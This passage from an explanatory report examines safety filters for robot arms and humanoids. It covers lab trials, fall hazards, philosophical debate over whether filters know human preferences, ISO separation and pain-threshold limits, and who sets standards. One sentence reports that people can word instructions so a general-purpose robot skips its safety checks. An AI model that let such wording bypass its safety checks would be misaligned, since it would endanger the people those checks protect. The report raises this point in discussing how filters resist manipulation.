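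Computing delays were a smaller problem in the switch study. The control loop was supposed to take 20 ms but overran 461 times, and the longest cycle took 36.8 ms. Even at the rolling robot's 1.5 m/s, a robot would travel only 2.5 cm in the extra 16.8 ms.

### When the filter has no command to send

In one attempt, the G1's arm froze for 61 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of the box around the wrong switch, where the software could no longer work out a valid direction for keeping the two apart, so the filter held the arm still. Since the arm didn't move, the same problem recurred for about 3,000 more cycles, until the operator asked for a manual return.

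Holding still is a sensible fallback beside a wall switch, but it could leave an arm pressing on a person or blocking their way out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter needs a timeout or some automatic way to recover.

They also found that a fallback can begin or end in the wrong place. When the operator kept pushing towards the wrong switch, the arm was supposed to retreat to its initial pose. At one standing position they tried, this pose was 4.92 cm from the box, inside the 5 cm limit. The software now accepts the map only if the initial pose is at least 10 cm from the box.

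In *Can I join you?*, Zhang, Jahanshahi and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of humanoids that shift position to make room for a newcomer, with a remotely controlled robot standing in for a person. They describe their CBF filter as a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions. The filter updates the newcomer's position at every control step but assumes that the newcomer stays still until the next one, and it cannot control where the newcomer goes. If the optimisation fails, the system sends a command of zero speed.

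In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, robots using a planner and the filter had no collisions in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, a crowded room, they still collided with the newcomer, and adding the filter to the planner reduced the share of video frames with a collision only from 1.72% to 1.45%. The filter also barely changed how often robots came uncomfortably close to each other. Each controller ran only once per setting, so small differences mean little. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person who approaches a group of robots shares responsibility for avoiding clearly unsafe movements, but a toddler can't take on that responsibility.

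### Humanoids have no simple safe stop

Unlike the rolling robot, which stays safe without power once it has stopped, a two-legged robot can fall over if it loses power. Suppose a robot of TOCABI's size, 100 kg and 1.8 m tall, topples like a rigid pole with its centre of mass halfway up. The fall releases about 880 joules, nearly eight times the kinetic energy of the same mass rolling at 1.5 m/s. The top of the robot hits the floor at about 7 m/s, and the robot can hit someone up to 1.8 m away, so a half-metre gap gives no protection from the fall.

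A humanoid's fallback has to be an active manoeuvre, because the robot may need another step or two to stop walking and then has to keep its balance for as long as it stands. This adds assumptions about the floor, the battery and every joint in the legs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the humanoid TOCABI could still lose its balance if the floor's height or friction differed from what the controller expected. The robot fell when they removed the torques that the balance controller calculated and left only the feedback at each joint.

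Avoiding a collision can also conflict with staying upright. A sudden stop may be the safest command for an arm that is about to hit someone, but it can push the robot off balance. A filter that checks only distances would accept that command.

Mint describes several remedies that makers have proposed. Neura Robotics' two-legged 4NE1 weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). If a knee stops responding, the robot is supposed to try to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapse onto itself, according to the company's founder, David Reger. This would shrink the area in which it could hit someone, but the robot could still injure a person holding on to it or crouching beside it. Dexmate avoids legs and puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, so its robots are hard to tip over. Nvidia has announced a safety system that stops a humanoid when its sensors detect a hazard. On a two-legged robot,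 such a stop has to leave the motors running. An international standards panel is studying loss of balance and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

Humanoids can also endanger people without falling. The same story mentions two mishaps that spread online: a humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. It doesn't report whether the child was injured or whether either robot had a safety filter. Humanoid makers told the reporter they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by one of these robots. A whole-body filter is meant to prevent a kick like that, but it would have to detect the child in time and stop the leg while the robot was balancing on the other one.

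### From the laboratory to the workplace

The laboratory results show that modern computers can run these filters fast enough on arms and humanoids, and that the filters can stop an operator from steering a robot into a known obstacle. They include too few trials to show that collisions are rare. If the 12 attempts with the wall switches were independent, a filter that let the tool hit the wrong switch in a fifth of attempts would still have about a 7% chance of passing all of them. About 30,000 approaches without a collision would be needed to be 95% confident that the risk per approach was below one in 10,000.

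Those approaches would also have to involve people behaving as they normally do. Experiments with balls, boxes and a second robot arm are a sensible place to start, because a failure hurts nobody. But a person can decide to change direction partway through a movement, which a ball can't, and an operator steering towards a box on purpose doesn't test what happens when a colleague reaches across the robot without looking.

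Evidence from deployment could fill this gap if companies reported how long their robots had worked within reach of people, how often the filters intervened, and how many contacts and near misses occurred. The makers' statement about serious injuries includes none of these figures. Agility's robots at the auto-parts factory work inside a cage, so even a long record without injuries there wouldn't show that a filter can protect someone standing next to them. The F-16's collision-avoidance system has a record from years of service, but it protects pilots from hitting the ground, which is fixed and mapped in advance.

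## Whether a filter knows what people want

People prefer not to be hurt, and a good safety filter reliably keeps a robot from hurting them, but this doesn't show that the robot knows what they prefer. Someone who knows that you don't want to be hurt will usually also notice when you want help, while a filter may not detect this.

### Methods that learn from people

Roboticists have several ways to find out what people want or avoid, and a filter uses none of them.

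| Method | What people supply | What the computer works out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | Demonstrations of a task | The goal that best explains the demonstrations |
| Training on comparisons | Choices between pairs of behaviours | A score that ranks behaviours as people did |
| Constraint inference | Demonstrations and a known goal | What the demonstrators avoided |
| Safety filter | A failure set and a motion model | Which commands keep the robot out of the failure set |

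*Constraint inference* looks most like a filter, because it also produces limits. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) defines it as finding the limits that best explain how people behaved while pursuing a known reward. Suppose ten hospital visitors walk from a door to a desk. Two routes are equally short, but one passes close to a patient's bed, and all ten visitors take the other. The chance of this is one in 1,024 if they chose at random, but 1 if a rule forbids walking past the bed. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely, so it would choose the rule. It could be wrong, because the visitors may have preferred not to disturb the patient but been willing to walk past the bed in an emergency.

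If visitors started to walk past the bed, a system that kept learning from them would eventually change its answer. A filter would enforce the same limits until someone edited them. (Some designers do derive a filter's limits from people's words or behaviour, with methods that a later section describes.)

### What a thermostat believes

The argument that a filter does know something about preferences relies on a broad view of what counts as knowledge. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. In his example, a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is for the room to be OK. By the same method, the rolling robot's filter can believe that there is still enough space to stop, and its goal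 is to keep a gap of half a metre.

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a system is a believer if one can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He excludes a lectern, because supposing that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know. Treating a robot with a safety filter as an agent does help predict its behaviour. Someone who has never seen the filter's code can assume that the robot wants to avoid hitting people, and correctly predict that it will slow down for a wheelchair user or a person stepping out from behind a shelf.

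People readily attribute awareness to robots. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot arm that prepared food beside a person. When someone approached, the arm's CBF filter increased the distance between them and turned the knife blade away. One participant felt safe because the robot "seemed aware of my movement".

However, being aware of someone's movement is much less than knowing what they want. McCarthy prefers to ascribe the fewest beliefs that still account for a machine's behaviour. The goal of keeping half a metre away already accounts for every command the filter sends, so adding a belief that people dislike being hit explains nothing more. Dennett points out that a thermostat's mechanism could equally control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states are hardly about heat. The rolling robot's filter is just as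 easy to reinterpret, because it would send the same commands if a wardrobe, which has no preferences, replaced the person.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives another reason for doubt. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and probably no single mechanical explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food therefore reveals a pattern that one would otherwise miss. A similar description of the rolling robot's filter reveals no such pattern, because one inequality already covers every correction it makes.

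Dennett denies that there is any "magic moment" in the transition from a simple thermostat to a system that represents the world. A robot that noticed winces, understood "stop" and asked before touching anyone would be a much better candidate for knowing what people want than a filter that measures only distances and speeds, which is close to the thermostat.

### When the wish changes

The forum post *grokking the intentional stance* suggests that predictions based on a system's supposed beliefs might also need to hold in new situations. For a filter, the most informative new situation is one where people want something different.

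If a patient asks a care robot to lift her out of a chair, a filter that enforces a half-metre gap blocks the lift, because its state includes her position but not her request. Designers of care robots can limit force instead of distance. In *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023), a robot pulls a sleeve over a person's arm while keeping the force on the body below a threshold. This limit allows contact but still doesn't account for the person's wishes. If she changes her mind halfway through and the force is low, the limit won't make the robot let go. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) combines force monitoring with feedback from the user, which provides information about the person's wishes that a force sensor can't. The paper reports that this combination improved both safety and the continuity of the task.

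Reaching for an object causes a similar problem. *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a minimum distance between a person's hand and the end of a robot arm. Suppose that distance is 10 cm, $\gamma$ is 2, and someone reaches at 0.5 m/s for a cup the arm is holding out. When the hand is 20 cm away, the distance may shrink at only 0.2 m/s, so the arm has to back away at 0.3 m/s. At 10 cm, it has to back away as fast as the person reaches. The filter would send the same commands if the person were reaching past the cup for the salt, but then backing away would help.

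Engineers can make handovers possible by adding information from other sources. The system in *Compliant Blind Handover Control for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) limits the arm's speed according to its distance from the person. It also recognises the physical handover and releases the object once the person holds it firmly. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) lets a filter relax the limit for a person's hand but gives priority to the limit for the head. The designers set that ranking, and it applies whether or not the person wants to be touched. In the wall-switch experiments, Liu and colleagues let the operator select a target, which the software then exempted from the filter's constraints.

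A person may also want a robot to hurt them slightly to prevent a worse injury. Suppose a forklift is reversing towards someone who hasn't noticed it, and a robot could push them clear but would bruise them. Nearly everyone would accept the bruise, but a filter that counts contact as failure blocks the push. Adding a collision with the forklift to the failure set doesn't help, because pushing and not pushing then both lead to failure, and the filter has no acceptable command.

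Suppose two households install the same filter. In one, a man wants the robot to keep its distance because it startles him. In the other, a woman with poor balance wants it close enough to lean on. The filter is identical in both homes, so it can't contain information about either wish. Both residents would also rather not be hurt, but the filter doesn't handle that preference as someone who knew about it would. A nurse, for example, knows that people dislike pain but can still give an injection to a patient who agrees to it, because she understands when the general rule doesn't apply. The filter makes no exceptions unless someone has programmed them, so it is more accurate to say that it serves the shared preference without having any information about it.

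### Knowledge that stays with the designers

The engineers who chose the failure set knew that people don't want to be hit. On this middle view, the filter only records what they knew. McCarthy suggests that a program might have to treat books similarly, by ascribing to them "a passive form of knowledge". The idea suits filters well because it explains how a robot can act on a fact about people that its software cannot discover.

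The record leaves out the designers' reasons for the half-metre limit, which might be to prevent injuries, to avoid crowding people or to allow for sensor errors. A better sensor would weaken only the last reason, so the number 0.5 alone doesn't show whether the limit could then be reduced. The reasons also matter because preventing injury doesn't guarantee comfort. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that a robot can feel unsafe even if it never causes a hazard, for instance because people can't predict what it will do. Hsu and colleagues place comfort and satisfaction in the performance objective, which the task policy pursues, rather than in the failure set.

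The middle view also clarifies who is responsible for a bad limit. McCarthy argues that we can judge a machine's actions morally only if we have a theory that ascribes to it beliefs about others' welfare. A filter has no such beliefs, so people who object to its limits should raise their objections with whoever set them.

### Safety ahead of everything else

A filter has no preferences of its own, but one can ask what kind of person would choose as it does. With a hard constraint, the robot acts like someone who would never accept a risk of failure for any amount of success at the task. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, express this attitude as an axiom called *Safety First*:

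$$\varepsilon\,o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \ \prec\ q \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

Here $o^{\dagger}$ is the unsafe outcome, $p$ and $q$ are any two prospects with only safe outcomes, and $\prec$ means "is worse than". Even if $p$ is a perfectly completed task and $q$ is a waste of time, adding any chance $\varepsilon$ of the unsafe outcome to $p$, however small, makes it worse than $q$.

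The axiom conflicts with a standard assumption of expected utility theory called *continuity*. Continuity requires that, for any prospect ranked between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between those two is equally good. Under Safety First, no such gamble exists when the worst prospect is the unsafe outcome and the other two are safe. A single reward therefore can't represent these preferences. They need two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected success at the task, and the second matters only when options tie on the first. Such preferences are called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

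Real filters only approximate strict priority. Suppose a robot can take three routes through a hospital:

| Route | Time | Risk of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 40 s | 3 in a million |
| Side corridor | 60 s | 1 in a million |
| Round the building | 300 s | 0.9 in a million |

Strict priority selects the route round the building, which takes four minutes longer than the side corridor and reduces the risk by one in ten million. A limit of one in a million allows the side corridor. A penalty of five seconds for each one in a million of risk makes the lobby the best choice. With a limit of zero, the robot can't go at all. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that an advantage of strict priority is that designers don't need to know in advance how much safety is attainable.

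A limit above zero can also lead to odd choices. If the limit is 2 in a million, the robot does best by tossing a coin to choose between the lobby and the side corridor, which gives an average risk of exactly 2 in a million and an average time of 50 seconds. Shakerinava and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, a robot following strict priority never needs to choose at random.

Strict priority matches how people feel about some choices. Hardly anyone would agree to be knocked over so that a tray of drinks could arrive ten seconds sooner. But people routinely accept tiny risks of serious injury for small benefits, such as when they cross a busy road to buy coffee. Someone who followed Safety First wouldn't cross if staying put was even slightly safer. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only objectives that can't be traded off, and that these may be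 less common in practice. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) instead presents a method for learning soft constraints, which the system can violate for a penalty.

Filter designers make such tradeoffs too, but in advance. An engineer who assumes that people walk at no more than 1.6 m/s accepts some risk to runners so that the robot can move at a useful speed. The filter then enforces the resulting limit as though safety had absolute priority, even when a particular person would gladly accept a little more risk.

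### The advantages of not modelling preferences

A filter that infers people's preferences can get them wrong. Wu and colleagues had a language model work out constraints for care tasks from the situation and the user's stated preferences. Even with a correct description of the scene, 9% to 14% of the constraints it produced were invalid, depending on the task, and it missed 5% to 11% of those that human annotators had identified. Such an error might make the robot block someone's view of the television. Wu and colleagues therefore let their filter relax the inferred constraints when necessary, while engineers set the limits that prevent collisions. Those limits can also be wrong, but they don't change with the model's inferences about what the user wants.

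A filter also has no model of people's preferences that someone could manipulate. A system that learns from people's approval may learn to please them rather than serve them well, and a user can lie to it about what someone else wants. Sinha and colleagues warn that people can word instructions so that a general-purpose robot skips its safety checks. A filter that takes no instructions can't be bypassed this way, although an attacker could still tamper with its sensors.

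Finally, other people can inspect the limits. An inspector can read that the rolling robot must keep half a metre away, measure whether it does, and argue that the distance should be greater. A judgement about personal space that is spread across the parameters of a neural network is much harder to find and dispute. A filter may use a neural network to estimate which states are safe, but its failure set can still be a short written rule.

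Care robots can keep some of these advantages by combining fixed limits with a separate system that learns preferences, as Wu and colleagues' robot does. But feeding requires the robot to touch the person, so for that task it switches to a controller that regulates force and triggers an emergency stop if the force gets too high. The decision to switch matters as much as any limit. If the robot wrongly concludes that someone wants to be fed, the force limit may prevent an injury, but it won't keep the spoon from touching their face.

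## Who chooses the safe set: standards, makers and law

Several organisations share the job of setting an industrial robot's limits. A standards committee writes general rules, and the robot's maker builds a machine that can meet them. A system integrator, the company that installs the robot for a particular job, works out the distances and speeds, and the employer decides who works nearby. Regulators decide how much of this the law requires, and the people who work next to the robot rarely make any of these decisions.

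The main rules are in ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 is for robot makers and Part 2 is for integrators, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. Until 2025, the rules for robots that share a space with people were in a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, incorporates most of that document's requirements. It puts the method for calculating separation distances in a binding annex and the figures for contact in an annex that only gives guidance. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work with a robot depends on the whole application, including whether the arm is holding a sponge or a knife.

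### Keeping a distance

Under *speed and separation monitoring*, a robot slows down or stops as a person approaches, so that it has stopped before they can touch it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066 for the smallest permitted gap:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

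The table shows this distance for the rolling robot at 1.5 m/s, assuming it takes 0.1 s to react. The sensor figures are invented for the example.

| Term | Meaning | Distance | Who mainly determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.36 m | Standards committee |
| $S_r$ | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 0.15 m | Robot maker |
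| $S_s$ | How far the robot travels while braking | 0.56 m | Robot maker and integrator |
| $C$ | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | Sensor maker and integrator |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m | Sensor maker |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.02 m | Robot maker |
| $S_p$ | Total | 2.39 m | |

More than half of the total comes from the person's walking speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s unless a sensor measures it. An employer who wants a smaller distance can buy better brakes or sensors, but can't simply assume that people walk more slowly. (ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes the hazards of mobile robots driving around, but the calculation works the same way for an arm.)

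The formula has no term for the half-metre gap that the rolling robot has had to keep so far. Its last three terms allow only for late detection and measurement errors. With perfect sensors, a robot could comply by stopping just as the person reached it. An engineer who wants it to stop further away has to add that distance.

The result also depends on whether the inputs are realistic. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation distance of 0.236 m for an arm moving at 5 m/s, before allowing for intrusion and errors in the person's position. The arm is taken to react in 4 ms and then stop in 0.1 s, within 5 cm. But an arm that slowed down evenly from 5 m/s over that time would travel 25 cm, which would raise the total to 0.44 m. An integrator therefore needs to measure the stopping distance instead of copying it from a data sheet.

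Integrators often turn the distance into zones on the floor. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner that monitors an inner and an outer zone. The robot runs at full speed when both are empty, slows down as someone crosses the outer zone, and stops when they enter the inner one. The paper's method tracks where workers stand, proposes new zones, and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space, which are mostly the employer's concerns. Workers' movements influence the design, but nobody has to ask workers whether they find the robot too close.

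Himmelsbach and colleagues propose that robots keep a smaller distance from driverless vehicles than from people, because hitting a vehicle costs only money. They suggest using thermal cameras to tell the two apart. The smaller distance would let a robot keep working when a vehicle delivers parts, but it makes misclassification dangerous, because the robot would also keep only that distance from a person mistaken for a vehicle. The system could make this mistake because clothing weakens a person's heat signal.

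### Touching without hurting

Under *power and force limiting*, a robot may touch people as long as the force and pressure stay below a limit for each part of the body. As *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains, this amounts to a speed limit that depends on the robot's mass and shape and on the body part it might hit. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, use a simple approximation for the peak force of an impact,

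$$F \approx v\sqrt{mc},$$

where $v$ is the impact speed, $m$ is the moving mass and $c$ is the stiffness of the body part. Suppose the mass is 4 kg, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre and the limit is 150 newtons, about the weight of 15 kg. The arm may then move at up to 0.47 m/s. Halving the force limit would halve the permitted speed.

ISO/TS 15066 sets the limits at the onset of pain and doesn't allow even slight injuries. Some of its figures come from a University of Mainz study funded by DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports that the researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers. A device pressed a small square plunger against 29 places on each person's body, steadily increasing the force until the person pressed a button to report pain.

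Pain thresholds varied widely between people and between parts of the body. At the chewing muscle, the median threshold was 15 newtons, but a tenth of the people felt pain at 9 newtons or less and another tenth only at 26 or more. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force than the others.

A committee that wants a single limit has to pick a point in this range. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) confirms that the standards work used values selected from the distribution. A limit at the median would let a robot cause pain in half the people it touched with the maximum permitted force. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which tested impacts on 37 people, used the 75th percentile for comparison with other studies. At that force, three quarters of people would have felt pain.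 Measurements show what share of people each limit would hurt, but the committee still has to decide what share is acceptable.

Pain is a fairly cautious limit for healthy adults, because it usually comes well before injury. The Mainz researchers recorded only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* tested 40 men and found that pain began at average forces between 24 and 107 newtons, depending on the body part. The highest force they could bear averaged between 90 and 430 newtons.

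DGUV (2019) reports that most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional. The Mainz study covered slow clamping by a fairly small, hard object, so the committee had to estimate the limits for impacts and blunt contact from older literature. Behrens and colleagues tested 112 men and women to help replace those estimates. They pressed objects against 28 places on the body and swung a pendulum at the same places, a little faster each time, until the person reported pain. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some regions. The team did not test the neck muscle, because doctors feared that an impact there could damage nerves that control vital functions.

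None of this gives a limit for children or frail people. Age made little difference in the Mainz study, but its participants were all between 18 and 66. DGUV warns that the results don't readily transfer to people who are ill, and *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* warns that the limits may not apply to children, elderly people or patients. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90 people, all Korean men.

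Scaling the adult figures down would not be enough. Someone with thin skin or brittle bones might be injured before feeling much pain, and someone with numb feet might not pull away. Body size matters too, because an arm that would touch an adult's hand could hit a small child in the face. In adults, the pain threshold at the chewing muscle was about a quarter of that at the fingertip.

### Writing the standard as a barrier function

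Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, turned the separation rule into a CBF for a UR10e, an industrial arm that they hung from the ceiling. The function is

$$h = d_{\min} - C,$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began an emergency stop now, and $C$ is the minimum permitted distance, 0.25 m. In the calculation, the robot keeps its speed for a reaction time of 0.15 s and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². The person keeps their current acceleration throughout. The controller then enforces $\dot h + \gamma h \ge 0$, with $\gamma = 9.65$, for every relevant pair of points on the robot and the person. It does this 500 times a second, using a camera that tracks 18 points on the person's body.

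To turn the standard into this constraint, the team had to make several choices that the separation formula leaves open, the most important being how to predict what the person will do next. Industrial filters usually treat the person as walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, whatever they are doing. ISO/TS 15066 also allows calculations that use the person's measured speed, and Parma and colleagues go further by using acceleration to predict how that speed will change.

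With these settings, the usual filter lets the robot approach a person standing still 0.6 m away at no more than 0.13 m/s. The new rule counts speeds of up to 1 m/s as safe at that distance, because the robot could still stop 0.25 m from a person who stays put. But if the person lunged forward at 1.6 m/s, a robot that could only brake would still be moving at about 0.8 m/s when they met.

The distance $C$ also has to cover detection delays, position errors and mistakes in predicting the person's movement, whereas the standard's formula has separate terms for the first two. It must also allow for body parts that the camera doesn't track. The skeleton format has points at the wrists but none on the fingers, so an outstretched hand could use up most of the 0.25 m.

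The team also chose to let the robot dodge as well as slow down. Method I picks the motion closest to the one needed to follow the planned path, within the limits set by the barrier. Method II can also slow the robot's progress along the path, and it limits how far each joint may stray so that the arm doesn't swing into equipment while avoiding a person. The team compared both with the usual filter in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds (just over four hours), using the same recorded human movements and pick-and-place task.

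| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average pace, as a share of the planned pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual filter | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| CBF, Method I | 994 | 63% | not applicable |
| CBF, Method II | 789 | 93% | 81% |

The average deviation from the path was also smaller with Method II, at 1.4 cm compared with 3.8 cm for Method I. On the real arm, it was 1.1 cm compared with 2.3 cm.

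Part of these impressive gains comes from no longer assuming that everyone is always walking towards the robot, so the comparison doesn't show how much the CBF itself contributes. An optimisation program chose the controller's settings to keep the robot moving quickly while minimising path errors and safety violations, so the settings trade off safety against output.

In the live test, $h$ became negative when a person moved quickly towards the robot. At some of those moments the arm was still moving towards them, because it could not reverse fast enough. Parma and colleagues call this potentially hazardous and suggest increasing $C$, which would make the robot more cautious. They still conclude that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but that is true only while people move as predicted and the arm can accelerate hard enough. The paper doesn't give the number of participants,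 so the test provides little evidence about how people's movements vary.

A robot can also follow the separation formula without qualifying for a safety certificate. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that engineers rate safety functions by how often they are likely to fail dangerously. The Siemens team gave its Unitree G1 humanoid a laser-based obstacle stop, but left it out of the formal safety case because nobody had established how reliable it was. A Python CBF running on a desktop computer, like the one for the UR10e, would have the same problem.

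### Robots outside factories

The limits in ISO 10218 are meant for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. The standard doesn't cover consumer products, healthcare, robots that lift people, or service robots that the public can approach, so it doesn't apply to a delivery robot in a hospital lobby or a humanoid in someone's kitchen.

ISO 13482 covers personal and commercial service robots. The current edition dates from 2014. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the final draft of a second edition was registered for formal approval in July 2025 and is still in the approval phase. The new edition takes physical contact with people into account but doesn't apply to industrial or medical robots.

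Machines that must balance need yet another set of rules. Ding and colleagues point out that existing machinery standards treat a machine without power as safe, which isn't true of a walking humanoid. They surrounded their humanoid's workspace with certified equipment, including a light curtain that sends a stop command when someone crosses it. In a comparable Siemens system, the parts that detect a problem and decide to stop have a combined rate of about six dangerous failures per billion hours. Ding and colleagues have no failure rate for the last step, in which the humanoid has to stop without falling.

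A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover such machines in industry, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ZDNet Korea reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025, that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and that ISO plans to publish it around May 2028. Humanoids made for homes will still need other rules, since the standard is for industrial machines.

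China wants to write many more standards in the same period. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from the industry ministry that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and for more than 200 companies to promote and implement them. The standards would cover testing, technology, safety, ethical requirements and assessments of social impact. The draft was published in August 2026, and most of the limits that would matter to a person standing near a robot have yet to be written.

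In the EU, standards also have a legal role. BSI describes Part 2 of ISO 10218 as one voluntary way to meet the requirements of the Machinery Directive. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, a machine that complies with it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A maker can prove safety in another way, but following the standard is usually easier. Standards bodies in 34 European countries must withdraw any conflicting national standards by March 2027.

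The new Machinery Regulation will replace the directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work. *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (Murphy, 2026) explains that a regulation applies directly in every member state. Manufacturers must show that their machines meet the essential safety requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. The law therefore makes the manufacturer answerable for the robot, but it leaves much of the detail, such as what walking speed to assume, to standards.

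### Who sits on the committees

Carole Franklin directs standards development at A3, an American trade association for the automation industry. In the ZDNet Korea report, she argues that ISO develops standards openly and by consensus, and that makers can avoid redesigning a robot for each country if many countries adopt the same standard. ISO also reviews its standards at least every five years. Expert committees are useful because people who have measured braking distances and investigated accidents know which assumptions tend to fail. A common minimum also makes it harder for makers to undercut competitors by neglecting safety.

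Franklin also says that standards are not laws, but companies have to comply when customers or regulators demand certification. The committees' decisions therefore have considerable force over people who took no part in them. BSI names robot makers, integrators and safety bodies as the main groups with a stake in ISO 10218, and employers, employees and service companies as others the standard can affect. It says all these groups had the opportunity to help draft it.

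Taking up that opportunity is expensive. According to Control Design, the revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years. The group writing ISO 25785-1 held its first three meetings in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul. A large robot maker can pay an engineer to attend, but a small trade union or a disability organisation may not be able to. Control Design reports that the head of the ISO 10218 working group works for Universal Robots, which makes the UR10e. Her experience is valuable, but her employer has a commercial interest in how fast such arms may move near people.

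This doesn't show that the limits favour robot makers. The Mainz study was financed by accident insurers, who have good reason to want low limits because they pay when workers get hurt. Yet that study also left out children, older people and people who were ill, so reducing the makers' influence wouldn't by itself get these groups included. There is also little research to draw on. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or social questions.

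The objection is strongest for the parts of a standard that are not technical. Engineers are the right people to work out how far a robot travels while braking, but they have no special authority to decide how many people a robot may hurt slightly, or whether its limits should protect someone who runs. A committee could publish those choices separately, with its reasons, and ask the people affected before settling them. At present, anyone who wants to check the contact limits in Part 2 has to buy the document from ISO for 227 Swiss francs. China's draft guideline was open for public comment for 30 days, but it is a plan for future standards and doesn't yet contain such limits.

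Engineers can also let people set some of a robot's boundaries themselves, as the next section describes. This works best for people who live or work with the robot, but a visitor who meets it once in a corridor still depends on limits that someone else chose.

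## Safe sets learned from people, language and images

A spill is harder to write as an inequality than a minimum gap. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) considers a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end. To define failure by formula, an engineer would need a model of how sweets slide about in soft packaging and the position of every sweet, which no camera can see inside the bag. As with the rolling robot, failure becomes unavoidable before it happens. Once the arm has yanked the bag upwards, slowing down no longer helps, even though nothing has fallen out yet.

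Other limits apply to empty space or depend on personal wishes. A robot shouldn't carry a cup of water over a laptop, but it may carry a dry sponge along the same path. A robot that maps only shapes can't tell an expensive rug from ordinary floor. Engineers have therefore tried to learn safe sets from demonstrations, spoken instructions, language models and labelled images. Each method relies on a different person's judgement and adds an assumption to the guarantee.

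### Copying people who are already careful

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, keep a hand-written failure set, such as two aircraft flying too close together. They learn the part that is usually harder to find, the barrier function $h$. Each recording of an expert supplies states $x_i$ and the commands $u_i$ that the expert chose there. A computer then searches for a smooth $h$ that meets three conditions:

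- $h$ is clearly positive at demonstrated states well inside the recorded region.
- $h$ is clearly negative at points in a thin layer just outside that region.
- At every demonstrated state, the expert's own command satisfies the barrier condition with some margin $c$ to spare.

The recordings cover only separate points, so the proof must also cover the states between them. Suppose every state in the region lies within $\varepsilon$ of a recorded one, and the difference between the two sides of the barrier condition changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The condition then holds throughout the region if $L\varepsilon \le c$. In a test with two state variables, $\varepsilon$ was about 0.0167 and $c$ was 0.01, so $L$ could be at most 0.6. The team checked that this test met all the proof's requirements.

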